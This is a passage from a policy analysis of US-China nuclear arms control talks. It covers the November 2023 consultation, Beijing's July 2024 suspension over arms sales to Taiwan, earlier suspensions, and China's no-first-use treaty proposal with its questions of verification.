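Nothing in the ministry's list refers to anybody's arsenal. The nearest headings are the Nonproliferation Treaty and cooperation among the five nuclear powers. Three years earlier the same department had been less shy. It named "nuclear arms control" among the subjects of a video consultation with Britain, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and UK Hold Consultation on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2020). With the Americans, who wanted to talk about China's new warheads, the phrase would have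 conceded more. ("Regular arms control" does not fill the gap. It is probably a mistranslation of "conventional arms control", since the Chinese word *changgui* covers both meanings and the notice about the British talks has "conventional arms" in the same sort of list.)

The ministry's line about respecting each other's "sovereignty, security and development interests" uses wording that Chinese officials use to cover Taiwan. Eight months later, Beijing gave arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for suspending the consultations. It had already stated that objection in general terms the only time the talks took place.

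### When the two sides had last met

News reports and specialists disagree about when the previous session took place. US officials told Reuters that the November 2023 consultation was the first since the Obama administration, and the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported the same in *China-US arms control consultations to build on trust ahead of APEC* (2023). Kuramitsu and Wan both date the previous session to 2018, while Wang, in *US calls on China to 'help avert unconstrained arms race'*, dates it to July 2019.

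Beijing's notices explain most of the disagreement. According to the Chinese government, the two countries held their seventh "consultation on strategic security and multilateral arms control" on 2 February 2015, led by Li Baodong, a Chinese vice foreign minister, and Rose Gottemoeller, a US under secretary of state. They may have held an eighth round before Obama left office, but that would not change that explanation.

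The officials kept meeting under Trump, but outside that numbered series. Wang Qun, then head of the Chinese arms control department, met a White House official in November 2017 and Christopher Ford in January 2018, and they talked mainly about North Korea, Iran and nonproliferation, according to notices from China's Foreign Ministry. In April 2018 the two governments held a "nuclear security dialogue", to which China sent police and customs officials as well as diplomats (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Third China-United States Nuclear Security Dialogue*, 2018). Kuramitsu also describes a 2018 meeting in Beijing at which officials exchanged views on their nuclear policies. The last of these meetings was Ford's visit to Fu Cong in July 2019.

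The US officials were therefore right that the November 2023 consultation was the first formal one since the Obama administration, and that is the best short description of it. If every published meeting between senior arms control officials counts, the previous one was in July 2019. Dating it to 2018 requires excluding Ford's 2019 visit on the grounds that it covered only nonproliferation, and the brief Chinese notice does not make clear whether it did. Sun and Stewart also each ranked below the vice minister and under secretary who met in 2015.

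### The American proposals and the wait for a reply

The State Department's statement mentioned "practical measures" without naming any. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) later reported the details from US officials. At the November meeting, the Americans had proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and "space deconfliction", meaning arrangements to keep the two countries' activities in orbit from colliding or causing alarm. This account comes only from the American side, but several officials gave consistent versions.

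None of these measures would have capped any country's weapons or required China to reveal how many it had, so the arsenal-size condition gives no reason to refuse them. Giving notice of a launch is no more of a burden for a country with 500 warheads than for one with 5,000, and China was already giving such notices to Russia.

Nine days after the Washington meeting, Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that their officials would continue "working-level consultations" in several areas, including arms control, but no date for further arms control talks followed. On 18 January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on the White House staff, said at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the United States wanted China to respond to its ideas on risk reduction and that "we're still waiting to see if they will" (*The U.S. Arms Control Agenda*, 2024). He added that it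 was "not really in our interest to just have meetings".

Stewart was more patient. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) quotes her as saying on 8 February, "We didn't see much substantive progress from this first engagement." She added that expecting substance from a first meeting after so many years was "not realistic". By April she was telling Kimball and Giacomo that China had still not taken up even launch notification. The only Chinese idea she had heard of was a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, known as "no first use", which Sun had put forward in February.

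A State Department spokesperson told Hammer (2024), in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*, published on 1 May, that Beijing had "declined a follow-on meeting" and given no substantive response to the American suggestions. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee the same two weeks later. Liu Pengyu, speaking for the Chinese embassy, said that Washington should "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them substantially. His reply addressed the request for limits but did not explain why China would reject a hotline.

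Other channels were open at the time. The two countries' top military officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023, and their defence officials held two days of talks at the Pentagon in January. On 14 May 2024, a day before Jenkins testified, Chinese and American delegations met in Geneva to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. So Beijing was declining nuclear talks in particular that spring, not official contact in general, and it had done so at least eleven weeks before it announced the suspension of July 2024.

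### By what standard did it fail?

A consultation can be useful even if it produces no agreement. Officials can ask each other questions, correct factual mistakes and set a date for the next meeting. Zhao (2024), in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, gives examples of mistakes that would be fairly easy to correct. Since at least 2020, Chinese experts had believed that the United States was putting conventional warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles. They also thought it was developing nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles. Zhao says that both beliefs are wrong. An American official could explain this in an afternoon using public documents.

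The November meeting fulfilled about a third of this modest standard. Both delegations asked questions, but the Americans got few answers and no date for a second meeting. The senior official told Reuters that he would not say "we learned anything new" about China's forces or doctrine. Stewart wanted to know, for example, how the buildup fitted a policy of no first use. She said that many American questions "couldn't be answered by China".

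Sun may have been unable to deliver much more than he did, whatever his instructions. China's diplomats do not run its nuclear forces, and Zhao argued that such meetings would stay symbolic unless Chinese defence officials, and ideally military officers, attended. Vaddi also wanted people with influence over China's nuclear posture to take part.

The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the format. Vaddi said that consultations should be "results oriented", a standard better suited to negotiations on risk reduction. The Washington meeting was normal for Sun's department, which routinely holds exchanges of views that end in a one-paragraph readout. It held one with Britain in 2020, and Sun held another with France in November 2025, which the ministry reported in two sentences (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and France Hold Consultations on Arms Control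 and Non-Proliferation* (2025)).

The two sides also valued different information. Vaddi said that Chinese experts emphasized "policy transparency", meaning explanations of doctrine and intentions, whereas Washington wanted facts about forces and plans. He thought that policy statements were worth little because an autocratic government could say one thing and do another. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kulacki (2024) concludes that each side probably left disappointed. The Americans had hoped for openness about Chinese forces, and the Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor.

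Some people valued the meeting simply because it had happened. Guerra (2023), in *US-China Nuclear Talks Offer Hope*, written for a Quaker lobbying group, called it "a commendable step away from an unchecked buildup", though she was writing on the day of the meeting, before either government had published its account. According to the Arms Control Association (2023), Daryl Kimball called it a modest yet important breakthrough because it gave the two sides a starting point for more concrete talks. His judgement was reasonable in November, but it depended on a second meeting, which China had declined by May 2024.

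A less generous reading is that Beijing was seeking goodwill before the summit, and the timing supports it. Arms control joined the list of consultations only in October, the meeting took place nine days before Xi sat down with Biden, and China would not schedule another afterward. Even the Global Times presented the meeting as part of a series meant to build trust before the summit, and quoted Yang Xiyu, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, as saying that such dialogues created "the necessary conditions" for the leaders to meet. But Washington was doing the same thing. Vaddi said that there was "certainly value on both sides" in holding a consultation before the leaders met. The summit probably explains the meeting's timing, but it does not show that Beijing had already decided there would be no other.

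An unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 suggests that some people in China still wanted to talk. Kulacki reports that China sent 17 people to meet American experts there, as well as a group of young scientists and analysts. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory who still advised the leadership, led the Chinese side. According to the American organiser, the Chinese said that their country would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and was not seeking numerical parity with the United States. Stewart had asked this kind of question in Washington, but these answers came from people who could not commit their government. One of the Chinese participants told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" in the process.

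## The suspension of July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan

By May 2024 American officials were complaining in public that China would not meet again. On 17 July a reporter from China News Service, a state agency, asked about the complaint at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing, and Lin Jian gave the ministry's account.

### What Lin said

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin said China would "hold off discussion" with the United States of another round of arms control consultations. He said that over the past "weeks and months" the United States had "continued to sell arms to Taiwan" despite China's repeated protests, and had "done things that severely undermine China's core interests and the mutual trust" between the two countries. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere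 for continuing the arms control consultations", and he put the responsibility "fully" on the United States.

He left open the possibility of resuming talks. He said China "stands ready to maintain communication" with the United States on international arms control, on the basis of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation, but that Washington must "respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange". He did not say what those conditions were.

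China's political-atmosphere condition is that talks cannot continue while US actions, above all arms sales to Taiwan, damage its core interests. It blocks more than the arsenal-size condition, because a gap in warhead numbers is a reason not to negotiate limits, while Lin ruled out even an exchange of views.

Most headlines overstated the suspension. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported that China had halted talks, and the agency report *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quoted Lin as suspending "negotiations". No negotiations were under way, and no second consultation had been scheduled. The ministry's English text describes China as holding off discussion "on a new round", and the Xinhua version in China Daily (2024) describes it as suspending talks "on a new round". Under either wording, China suspended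 discussion of whether to hold another consultation.

Lin confirmed a refusal that was already at least eleven weeks old and gave a reason for it. The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales* calls this the first public Chinese confirmation that the talks had stalled. The question came from a friendly source, so the ministry may have wanted its reason on the record.

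### The arms sales and the other grievances

Lin did not list the sales he meant. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages that Washington announced after the November consultation. The table adds aid from before the consultation and after the suspension, including two shipments from existing US stocks that the Cato Institute's *Taiwan Arms Backlog, September 2024 Update* (2024) records.

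| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US sends weapons from its own stocks | $345 million |
| August 2023 | US offers Taiwan military financing for the first time | $80 million |
| 6 November 2023 | Arms control consultation in Washington | |
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| 21 February 2024 | Tactical data link | $75 million |
| April 2024 | Congress appropriates military financing | $2 billion |
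| 1 May 2024 | State Department says China has declined a second meeting | |
| 5 June 2024 | Parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions | $360 million |
| 17 July 2024 | Lin announces the suspension | |
| September 2024 | Second shipment from US stocks | $567 million |

The weapons approved in June are the most warlike items on the list. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024), a notice named after Taiwan's unofficial embassy, covers up to 291 ALTIUS drones for about $300 million. A second notice covers 720 Switchblade 300s, small missiles that circle before they strike, for about $60 million. These were approvals of possible sales, and Liang points out that approvals do not always lead to contracts or deliveries.

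The $2 billion was a different kind of support, military financing, in which the United States gives or lends a government money to buy American weapons. Washington normally reserves it for sovereign states, so Beijing had grounds to see a political step as well as a military one. (The Spokesman-Review describes the money as grants for the Asia-Pacific region, whereas Liang assigns it to Taiwan.) But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Defense Issues for Congress*, Congress had first authorised such financing for Taiwan earlier, in the defence act for 2023, and that year the State Department told Congress it intended to spend $135 million on it.

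China and the United States had other disputes in 2024 besides the arms sales. In April the US Army took a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise, the kind of deployment that Fu Cong had warned about in 2020. In May Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. At the same briefing on 17 July, Lin promised to retaliate against new US visa restrictions on Chinese officials and criticised American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to limit chip exports to China. China also added to the tension by holding large military exercises around Taiwan on 23 and 24 May, days after the inauguration of a new president there.

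### Do talks need trust?

Lin's argument is an example of linkage because it makes talks on nuclear weapons depend on American conduct towards Taiwan. He reasoned that the talks need mutual trust and must wait because arms sales to Taiwan destroy that trust.

The premise that arms control talks require trust is doubtful as a general rule. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used, and within three weeks he was in Moscow signing the first treaty limits on strategic weapons. Leonid Brezhnev did not trust him, and the two sides relied on satellites to check what the other was doing. A consultation needs even less trust than a treaty, because neither side commits itself to anything. Jake Sullivan said in January 2024 that the aim with Beijing was "to address misperceptions and miscommunication, to avoid major surprises". Those dangers are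 greatest between governments that distrust each other. The same reasoning applies to the proposed hotline and launch notices, which China had left unanswered.

Sullivan had called keeping nuclear talks apart from other disputes the bedrock of nuclear security, but Washington has not kept to this principle either. The Nixon administration made linkage a doctrine in 1969, when it tried to tie arms talks to Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off a vote on the SALT II treaty after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The Biden administration broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia in February 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine. An invasion is a much graver cause than an arms sale, but in both cases a government suspended nuclear talks over a separate dispute.

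Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied to Lin the same day. VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States* quotes him as calling the decision "unfortunate" and saying that China had chosen "to follow Russia's lead" in holding that arms control could not proceed amid other disputes. He said this approach "undermines strategic stability" and raises the risk of an arms race. He added that Washington would keep strengthening the defences of its allies and partners and remained open to "concrete risk-reduction measures" if China was willing too.

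Miller's comparison with Russia fits the argument better than it fits the consequences. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped supplying data the treaty required, whereas China put off a meeting it had no duty to attend. Miller's reply also offered nothing on Taiwan, understandably, since the Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to making weapons available for the island's defence. Both governments were saying that their Taiwan policies were not negotiable, but only Beijing made the nuclear talks depend on the issue.

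There is a more persuasive case for linkage than Lin's, and it does not depend on trust. China objects to the arms sales and has few ways to penalize Washington for them. The Biden administration clearly wanted the consultations more than Beijing did, so China gave up almost nothing by withholding them in protest. On this view, the suspension was a penalty, regardless of whether the talks could have been useful.

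But on 12 July China had already penalized arms sales to Taiwan by announcing countermeasures against six US military companies and five of their executives. Three days later, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024), Lin called Taiwan "the first red line that cannot be crossed" in relations with the United States. He cited the joint communiqué of August 1982, in which Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Since the grievance is decades old, the question is why it stopped arms control consultations in 2024 when it had not prevented one in 2023.

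### Sales before and after the consultation

American arms sales were no obstacle in November 2023, although there had been plenty of them. Taiwan's Presidential Office's *Presidential Office thanks Biden administration for announcing its 15th military sale* counts the package of 18 June 2024 as the fifteenth since 2021. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC President Follow-up Comments Examining Data on Taiwan Arms Sales*, from an industry body that wants more sales, gives $1.86 billion for 2023. Taking away the December package leaves about $1.56 billion that Washington approved in the ten months or so before the consultation. In the eight months between the consultation and Lin's statement it approved about $1.04 billion. The monthly rate fell slightly, from about $150 million to about $125 million. (The council's total of $0.96 billion for 2024 should not be set against the one for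 2023, because it leaves out a package of about $2 billion that Washington announced that October.)

The order of events is a bigger problem for Lin's explanation. Only $375 million of the approved sales came between the consultation and 1 May, when the State Department said that China had declined to meet. The June packages, nearly two-thirds of the total, came afterwards, so they cannot have caused the original refusal. When the law with the $2 billion in financing was signed on 24 April, Beijing had already left the American proposals unanswered for more than five months. Only the December sale came before Pranay Vaddi, of the White House staff, said in January that he was still waiting to hear.

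Lin's explanation could still be right if Beijing agreed to one consultation in the hope that arms sales would slow, then lost patience when they continued. The record doesn't exclude this, but if Beijing had been waiting for restraint, it would probably have said so when it declined the meeting. Its embassy spokesman, answering the American complaint that spring, instead talked about the size of the US arsenal and "megaphone diplomacy".

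### Which channels stayed open

Arms sales do not seem to have ruined the atmosphere for talks in general, because most other sensitive channels did not close and some were reopening while the sales went on. The two countries' top military officers held a video call in December 2023, within a week of the $300 million sale. Naval and air officers from the two sides resumed their regular safety meetings in April 2024, the month before the Geneva talks on artificial intelligence. On 31 May Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, met Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, in Singapore. It was the first such meeting in 18 months, and US officials told Liang and Kuramitsu that concerns about nuclear weapons were on the agenda.

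The suspension had little effect on other diplomatic and military contacts. Within days, Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese delegation in Washington, spoke in Geneva to the committee that prepares the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference (Sun, 2024, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). On 27 July Antony Blinken and Wang Yi met in Laos for what the US State Department called "open and productive discussions" (*Secretary Blinken's Meeting with People's Republic of China (PRC) Director*, 2024). Sullivan went to Beijing in late August and met Xi and the most senior general under him. In September the two sides' regional commanders spoke by video, and defence officials held their annual policy talks in Beijing.

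Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos that November, after the October package, and Beijing again blamed arms sales to Taiwan. So China's demand for the right political atmosphere applies to more than nuclear talks. But the refusal prevented only one meeting, and the channel between the two ministries stayed open.

Biden and Xi had approved both arms control consultations and military contacts in San Francisco. Beijing suspended the consultations, at which Americans asked about its new warheads, but kept up the military contacts, which help prevent collisions between ships and aircraft near its coast. The arms sales to Taiwan cannot explain why Beijing treated the two differently, since the sales were the same in both cases.

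### The suspensions of 2010 and 2022

Disputes over Taiwan had led China to break off talks with the United States before. On 30 January 2010, a day after the Obama administration notified Congress of a $6.4 billion arms package, Beijing suspended military exchanges and threatened to sanction the companies involved. It also postponed a consultation between vice ministers on strategic security, arms control and nonproliferation, which makes 2010 the closest precedent for what Lin announced. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and narcotics.

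| Suspension | What China stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010, arms sales | Military exchanges; an arms control consultation | Formal defence talks resumed after about 10 months |
| August 2022, Pelosi's visit | Three military channels; cooperation in five other fields | About 3 months before the leaders agreed to resume climate talks; 17 to 25 months for the military channels |
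| July 2024, arms sales | Discussion of a second arms control consultation | No end date; three-power pledge of dialogue after 28 months, without a timetable |

China restored military contact after both earlier suspensions without getting what it had demanded, each time around a meeting of leaders that it wanted to go well. Washington did not withdraw the 2010 arms package, but Beijing received Robert Gates, the defence secretary, in January 2011, just before Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Washington also never promised that a speaker of the House would stay away from Taiwan, and Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023, during the second suspension. After the San Francisco summit, China still restored the military channels it had suspended in 2022.

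Nuclear diplomacy did not stop completely in 2010 either. Hu attended Obama's summit on nuclear security in Washington that April, less than three months after the postponement, and in May 2011 the two governments opened a new strategic security dialogue that included military officers. These cases suggest that China uses suspensions as temporary penalties and does not announce when they will end. The 2024 suspension has lasted longer than the others. The value of the arms sales does not explain this, since the sales that Lin complained about were worth about a sixth of the 2010 package.

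### Kulacki's wider reading

A week after the announcement, Kulacki wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists that reporters had interpreted it too narrowly. Lin had mentioned arms sales, but also other US actions that he did not name. Kulacki took these to be the decisions of two successive administrations to define China as a "strategic competitor", impose tariffs, discourage scientific cooperation, restrict Chinese access to technology and step up military activity around China. He concluded that Chinese leaders had lost faith in the talks because they saw no sign that any of this would change.

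Kulacki gave particular weight to the unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. One long-standing Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that "the window of opportunity" to avoid an arms race had closed, and that the United States was to blame. Other participants were less pessimistic, though not encouraging. According to Kulacki, senior officials received summaries of the experts' views, and it is "highly likely" that those views influenced the decision to suspend the talks.

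Lin's wording partly supports Kulacki's reading, since Lin joined two complaints with an "and" and the agency translation refers to a "series of negative actions". But Chinese officials use "core interests" primarily to refer to Taiwan, which Lin himself had placed "at the core of China's core interests" two days earlier. Kulacki also goes slightly beyond the text when he says Lin called mutual trust a "necessary condition" for talks. Lin asked for "necessary conditions" without defining them.

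Kulacki's account explains the timing better than Lin's, because disappointment with the talks could have set in at any time after November 2023, regardless of the June sales. The Shanghai meeting can only have confirmed that disappointment, since Vaddi was already waiting for an answer in January. Kulacki infers that the experts' views mattered to the leadership, but he names no official who said so. If he is right, though, Washington could not have brought China back by pausing arms sales, because Beijing's real objection was to American policy towards China as a whole.

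The American election is a simpler possible reason for delay. Beijing had little to gain from consultations with an administration that might be gone in six months. Trump, then the Republican candidate, said in an interview published the day before Lin's statement that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence. No Chinese official has cited the election as a reason, and it cannot explain the silence of the previous winter.

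### Condition or occasion

A government with a real condition for talks should set it before refusing to talk, say what would satisfy it, apply it to comparable talks, and return when the other side complies. A government looking for an excuse can be vague about all of this. Lin's condition does badly on timing and consistency, and nobody outside Beijing could say whether meeting it would take an end to all arms sales, smaller sales, or a few months without any. Beijing's anger over Taiwan can still be sincere, even if it chose to express that anger by giving up a meeting it did not want.

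Later events are a partial test of whether compliance matters. In December 2025 Trump approved arms for Taiwan worth $11 billion, roughly ten times the sales that Lin had complained about. Business Standard's *Taiwan may take backseat when Xi, Trump meet for third time* (2026) reports that this package is going ahead. Xi nevertheless received Trump in Beijing five months later. In November 2026 he put his name to the declaration, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks with no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If arms sales ruled out nuclear dialogue in 2024, the much larger package should have ruled it out in 2026.

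Beijing had meanwhile obtained a delay in arms sales. Trump has held back a further package of $14 billion, and in May he said it could serve as a bargaining chip with China, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. Xi may have seen the delay as a partial concession, but he still pressed for more, telling Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, as The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'* reports. United Daily News's *川習會前 美學者籲先批准小規模對台軍售* (2026) summarises an article in which Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund and her co-authors argue that Beijing takes the delay as proof that it has a say in when Washington sells arms. They want the sales to proceed and expect any Chinese retaliation to be limited and temporary, as they judge it was after December 2025.

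Beijing's response to the $14 billion package could settle more about why it suspended talks in 2024 than the argument over Lin's wording has. If Trump approves the package after a date is set for the nuclear dialogue and Beijing still attends, arms sales were probably not what kept China away in 2024. If Beijing cancels the meeting but keeps its military and trade talks with Washington, its condition on arms sales will look real but limited to nuclear matters. The most awkward result for Washington would be if no date is ever set, because Beijing would then not need to give a reason for staying away.

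## What China has offered or accepted instead

On 12 July 2024, five days before Lin Jian announced the suspension, China made its own nuclear proposal in a working paper for the committee preparing the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference. China asked the five recognised nuclear powers to promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first (Alberque 2025, Pacific Forum).

### The pledge and the proposed treaty

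China made its no-first-use pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and has repeated it ever since. The pledge has no exceptions, so a Chinese leader who kept it would have to accept defeat in a conventional war, even one over Taiwan, rather than use nuclear weapons first. China also promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs outlined a very short treaty in its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). The parties would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and would support a separate treaty protecting countries without them. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The Nonproliferation Treaty has a similar withdrawal clause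 but requires three months' notice. China's draft elements include no notice period and no inspections, data exchanges or other means of verifying compliance. China would also accept a political statement instead of a treaty.

China first sent the other four powers a draft no-first-use treaty in January 1994. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* traces the current version to a Nonproliferation Treaty meeting in August 2023. China repeated the proposal at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2024 and at the Security Council in March. It does not seem to have raised the idea in Washington. By Mallory Stewart's account, the Chinese delegation made no proposals at the consultation of November 2023, which was the obvious place to seek American agreement if that was Beijing's main aim. China instead chose audiences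 full of countries without nuclear weapons, many of which have called for no first use. That looks more like a campaign to embarrass the other nuclear powers than an attempt to start negotiations, although China might still have been glad to get a treaty.

### Declared intentions as transparency

Fu Cong had already explained why Beijing thinks its no-first-use pledge should count for so much in an October 2020 interview with Kommersant, published by China's Foreign Ministry. He distinguished transparency about nuclear doctrine from transparency about numbers. On doctrine, he said, China was "the most transparent among all the nuclear weapon states", because its pledge was unconditional and its weapons were only for deterring or answering a nuclear attack. He said China had to stay vague about numbers so that enough of its small force would survive. Given American hostility, he concluded,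 nobody could expect China to be transparent about both.

In November 2025 the government adopted the same argument in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), its third white paper on arms control after those of 1995 and 2005. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, this was also Beijing's first statement of nuclear policy since the public learned of its rapid buildup. The government writes that each country should practise transparency voluntarily and according to its own conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. It calls no first use "the most practical measure of transparency". It does not state how many warheads China has, but it does count its publications on the subject, including ten defence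 white papers and six reports under the Nonproliferation Treaty.

In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Rust (2025) expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal, but thought such detail had never been likely.

Fu's claim is stronger than it sounds, because governments often care more about what a nuclear power would do than about how many weapons it has. When Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, Washington was not alarmed because it does not doubt British intentions. Most nuclear powers are also deliberately vague about when they would use their weapons. In a working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, Oliker, Staerk and colleagues explain that governments want adversaries to overestimate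 the risk that lesser provocations would bring a nuclear response. China's declared policy on when it would use nuclear weapons is much clearer.

The same working paper weakens Fu's case for hiding the total. Its example of information that would endanger a retaliatory force is the location of mobile launchers and submarines, which an adversary could not learn from knowing that China had 620 warheads.

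### What could anyone check?

In a January 2022 interview (CGTN's *Transcript*, 2022), Fu said that no first use was "not only a declaratory policy" but also affected the size of China's arsenal and how it deployed its weapons, including their level of alert. Outsiders can observe some of this, so his statement suggests a way to test the pledge.

It is hard to tell from the size of China's arsenal whether the country intends only to retaliate. Fu told CGTN that China might be "expanding a little bit", but SIPRI estimates that its total has nearly doubled since 2020. Even so, a country that intends only to retaliate may need more warheads if its opponent gets better at destroying them on the ground or shooting them down, as Fu also argued.

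Observers can learn more from the alert level of China's forces. Because China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, preparing a surprise attack would take time and might reveal the plan. Adam Mount, an American nuclear policy analyst, notes in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (2024) that the Pentagon expects China to prepare many of its new silo and submarine missiles to launch on warning, even if its mobile missile units keep their warheads in central storage.

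Launching on warning means firing when satellites and radars report incoming missiles, before any of them has landed. Fu, however, had told CGTN that China would retaliate only "after we are attacked". China could say that launching on warning respects its no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have fired first, but after a false alarm China's launch would be the first use. A force kept ready to launch on warning could also fire within minutes without any warning of an attack. The white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. The change seems small so far, since SIPRI counts only about 34 deployed warheads, but the new silos make a much larger change possible.

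Mount also reports that the Pentagon believes China "probably seeks" lower-yield warheads, which would let it answer a limited nuclear strike in kind. They would be just as suited to starting a limited nuclear war, so their existence would be weak evidence of China's intentions.

The no-first-use pledge is weak evidence against a surprise nuclear attack, the danger an opponent worries about most, because a government planning one would have every reason to keep making the pledge. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, and West German officials who later opened East German military files found plans for early nuclear strikes in Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Storing warheads separately from missiles is better evidence than a declaration because a government would have to stop doing it in order to attack.

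China's no-first-use pledge still has some value. China has maintained it for more than sixty years, would suffer diplomatically for dropping it, and kept a small, low-alert force for most of that time. Mount concludes that it may matter more "to do and discuss no first use" than to declare it. The treaty China proposed would not require its parties to do either, and they could put every warhead on a missile the day after signing.

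It is also unclear what China would gain from the treaty. An American promise not to strike first would add little to China's security unless Beijing trusted it, and if Beijing did trust it, much of Fu's reason for hiding the number of warheads would disappear. In the white paper, China asks the largest nuclear powers to make cuts that are "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding", a stricter standard than it sets for its own treaty.

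China accepts verification of other weapons, so its objection to US nuclear proposals is not to foreign inspectors in general. By the end of 2024, according to China's State Council Information Office, international inspectors had made 701 visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites, more than in any other country. China also says it supports a legally binding verification system for the treaty on biological weapons. Both treaties ban a whole class of weapons for every member, and an international body, rather than a rival country, carries out the chemical inspections.

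### Why Washington declined

American officials did not flatly reject the proposal at first. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo in 2024 that she would "love" to question Chinese officials about it, particularly about how a country could simply declare such a policy "when everything you're doing or developing seems inconsistent". She wanted the same conversation to cover the American proposals on risk reduction. Pranay Vaddi of the White House staff said the United States would not "shy away" from the subject, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*. Liang and Kuramitsu reported that Bonnie Jenkins told senators that several agencies would have to consider the proposal together, and that she had questions about how the policy fit with China's buildup.

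By August 2024 the US tone was harsher. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that the working paper looked like "an attempt to deflect responsibility" for China's unwillingness to talk. The official also said that the paper followed the suspension of consultations, but China submitted it five days before Lin announced the suspension. The suspicion is still reasonable, because China had already declined a second meeting by May.

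Besides the buildup, US commitments to allies were an obstacle to a mutual no-first-use pledge. The United States has long kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to reassure allies who might face a conventional attack too strong for them to stop. A mutual pledge with China would remove that protection from allies such as Japan. Fu knew this and complained to CGTN that Japan was "the most vocal opponent" of an American no-first-use policy, which he found perplexing because Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack.

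Alberque makes the broadest case against the proposal, arguing that wider adoption of no first use could make war more likely because states with weaker conventional forces rely on the nuclear threat to discourage attack. He cites Pakistan's fear of India's conventional superiority as an example. He also writes that the other four recognised nuclear powers rightly regard the Chinese plan as a non-starter. This overstates Russia's opposition, since Russia exchanged no-first-use pledges with China in 1994, although it shows no sign of wanting the same arrangement with Washington.

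The American objections are hard to reconcile. If the pledge means nothing because nobody can check it, Washington would lose nothing by making it and Tokyo would have no reason to fear it. The best answer is that the pledge would bind the United States more than China. Allies, Congress and the press would hold an American president to it and notice when war plans contradicted it, whereas outsiders can see much less of China's planning. That is a good argument against signing a pledge that nobody can check, but a weaker one against discussing it, as Stewart and Vaddi had offered to do.

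The two governments never held that discussion. The American proposals for a hotline and launch notices would have been easier to test, since either side could have seen within months whether they worked. Some campaigners saw no need to choose between the Chinese and American proposals. CND Salisbury's *The NPT* describes a statement, drafted for the July 2024 treaty meeting, that highlighted both. China had hoped to get its proposal into the outcome documents of the 2026 review conference and, according to its Foreign Ministry, included it among its papers for that meeting. The conference ended without a final document.

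### What China has accepted

China has taken part in several measures that limit nobody's arsenal. The table adds the chemical inspections for comparison.

| Measure | With whom | What China gives | Standing duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
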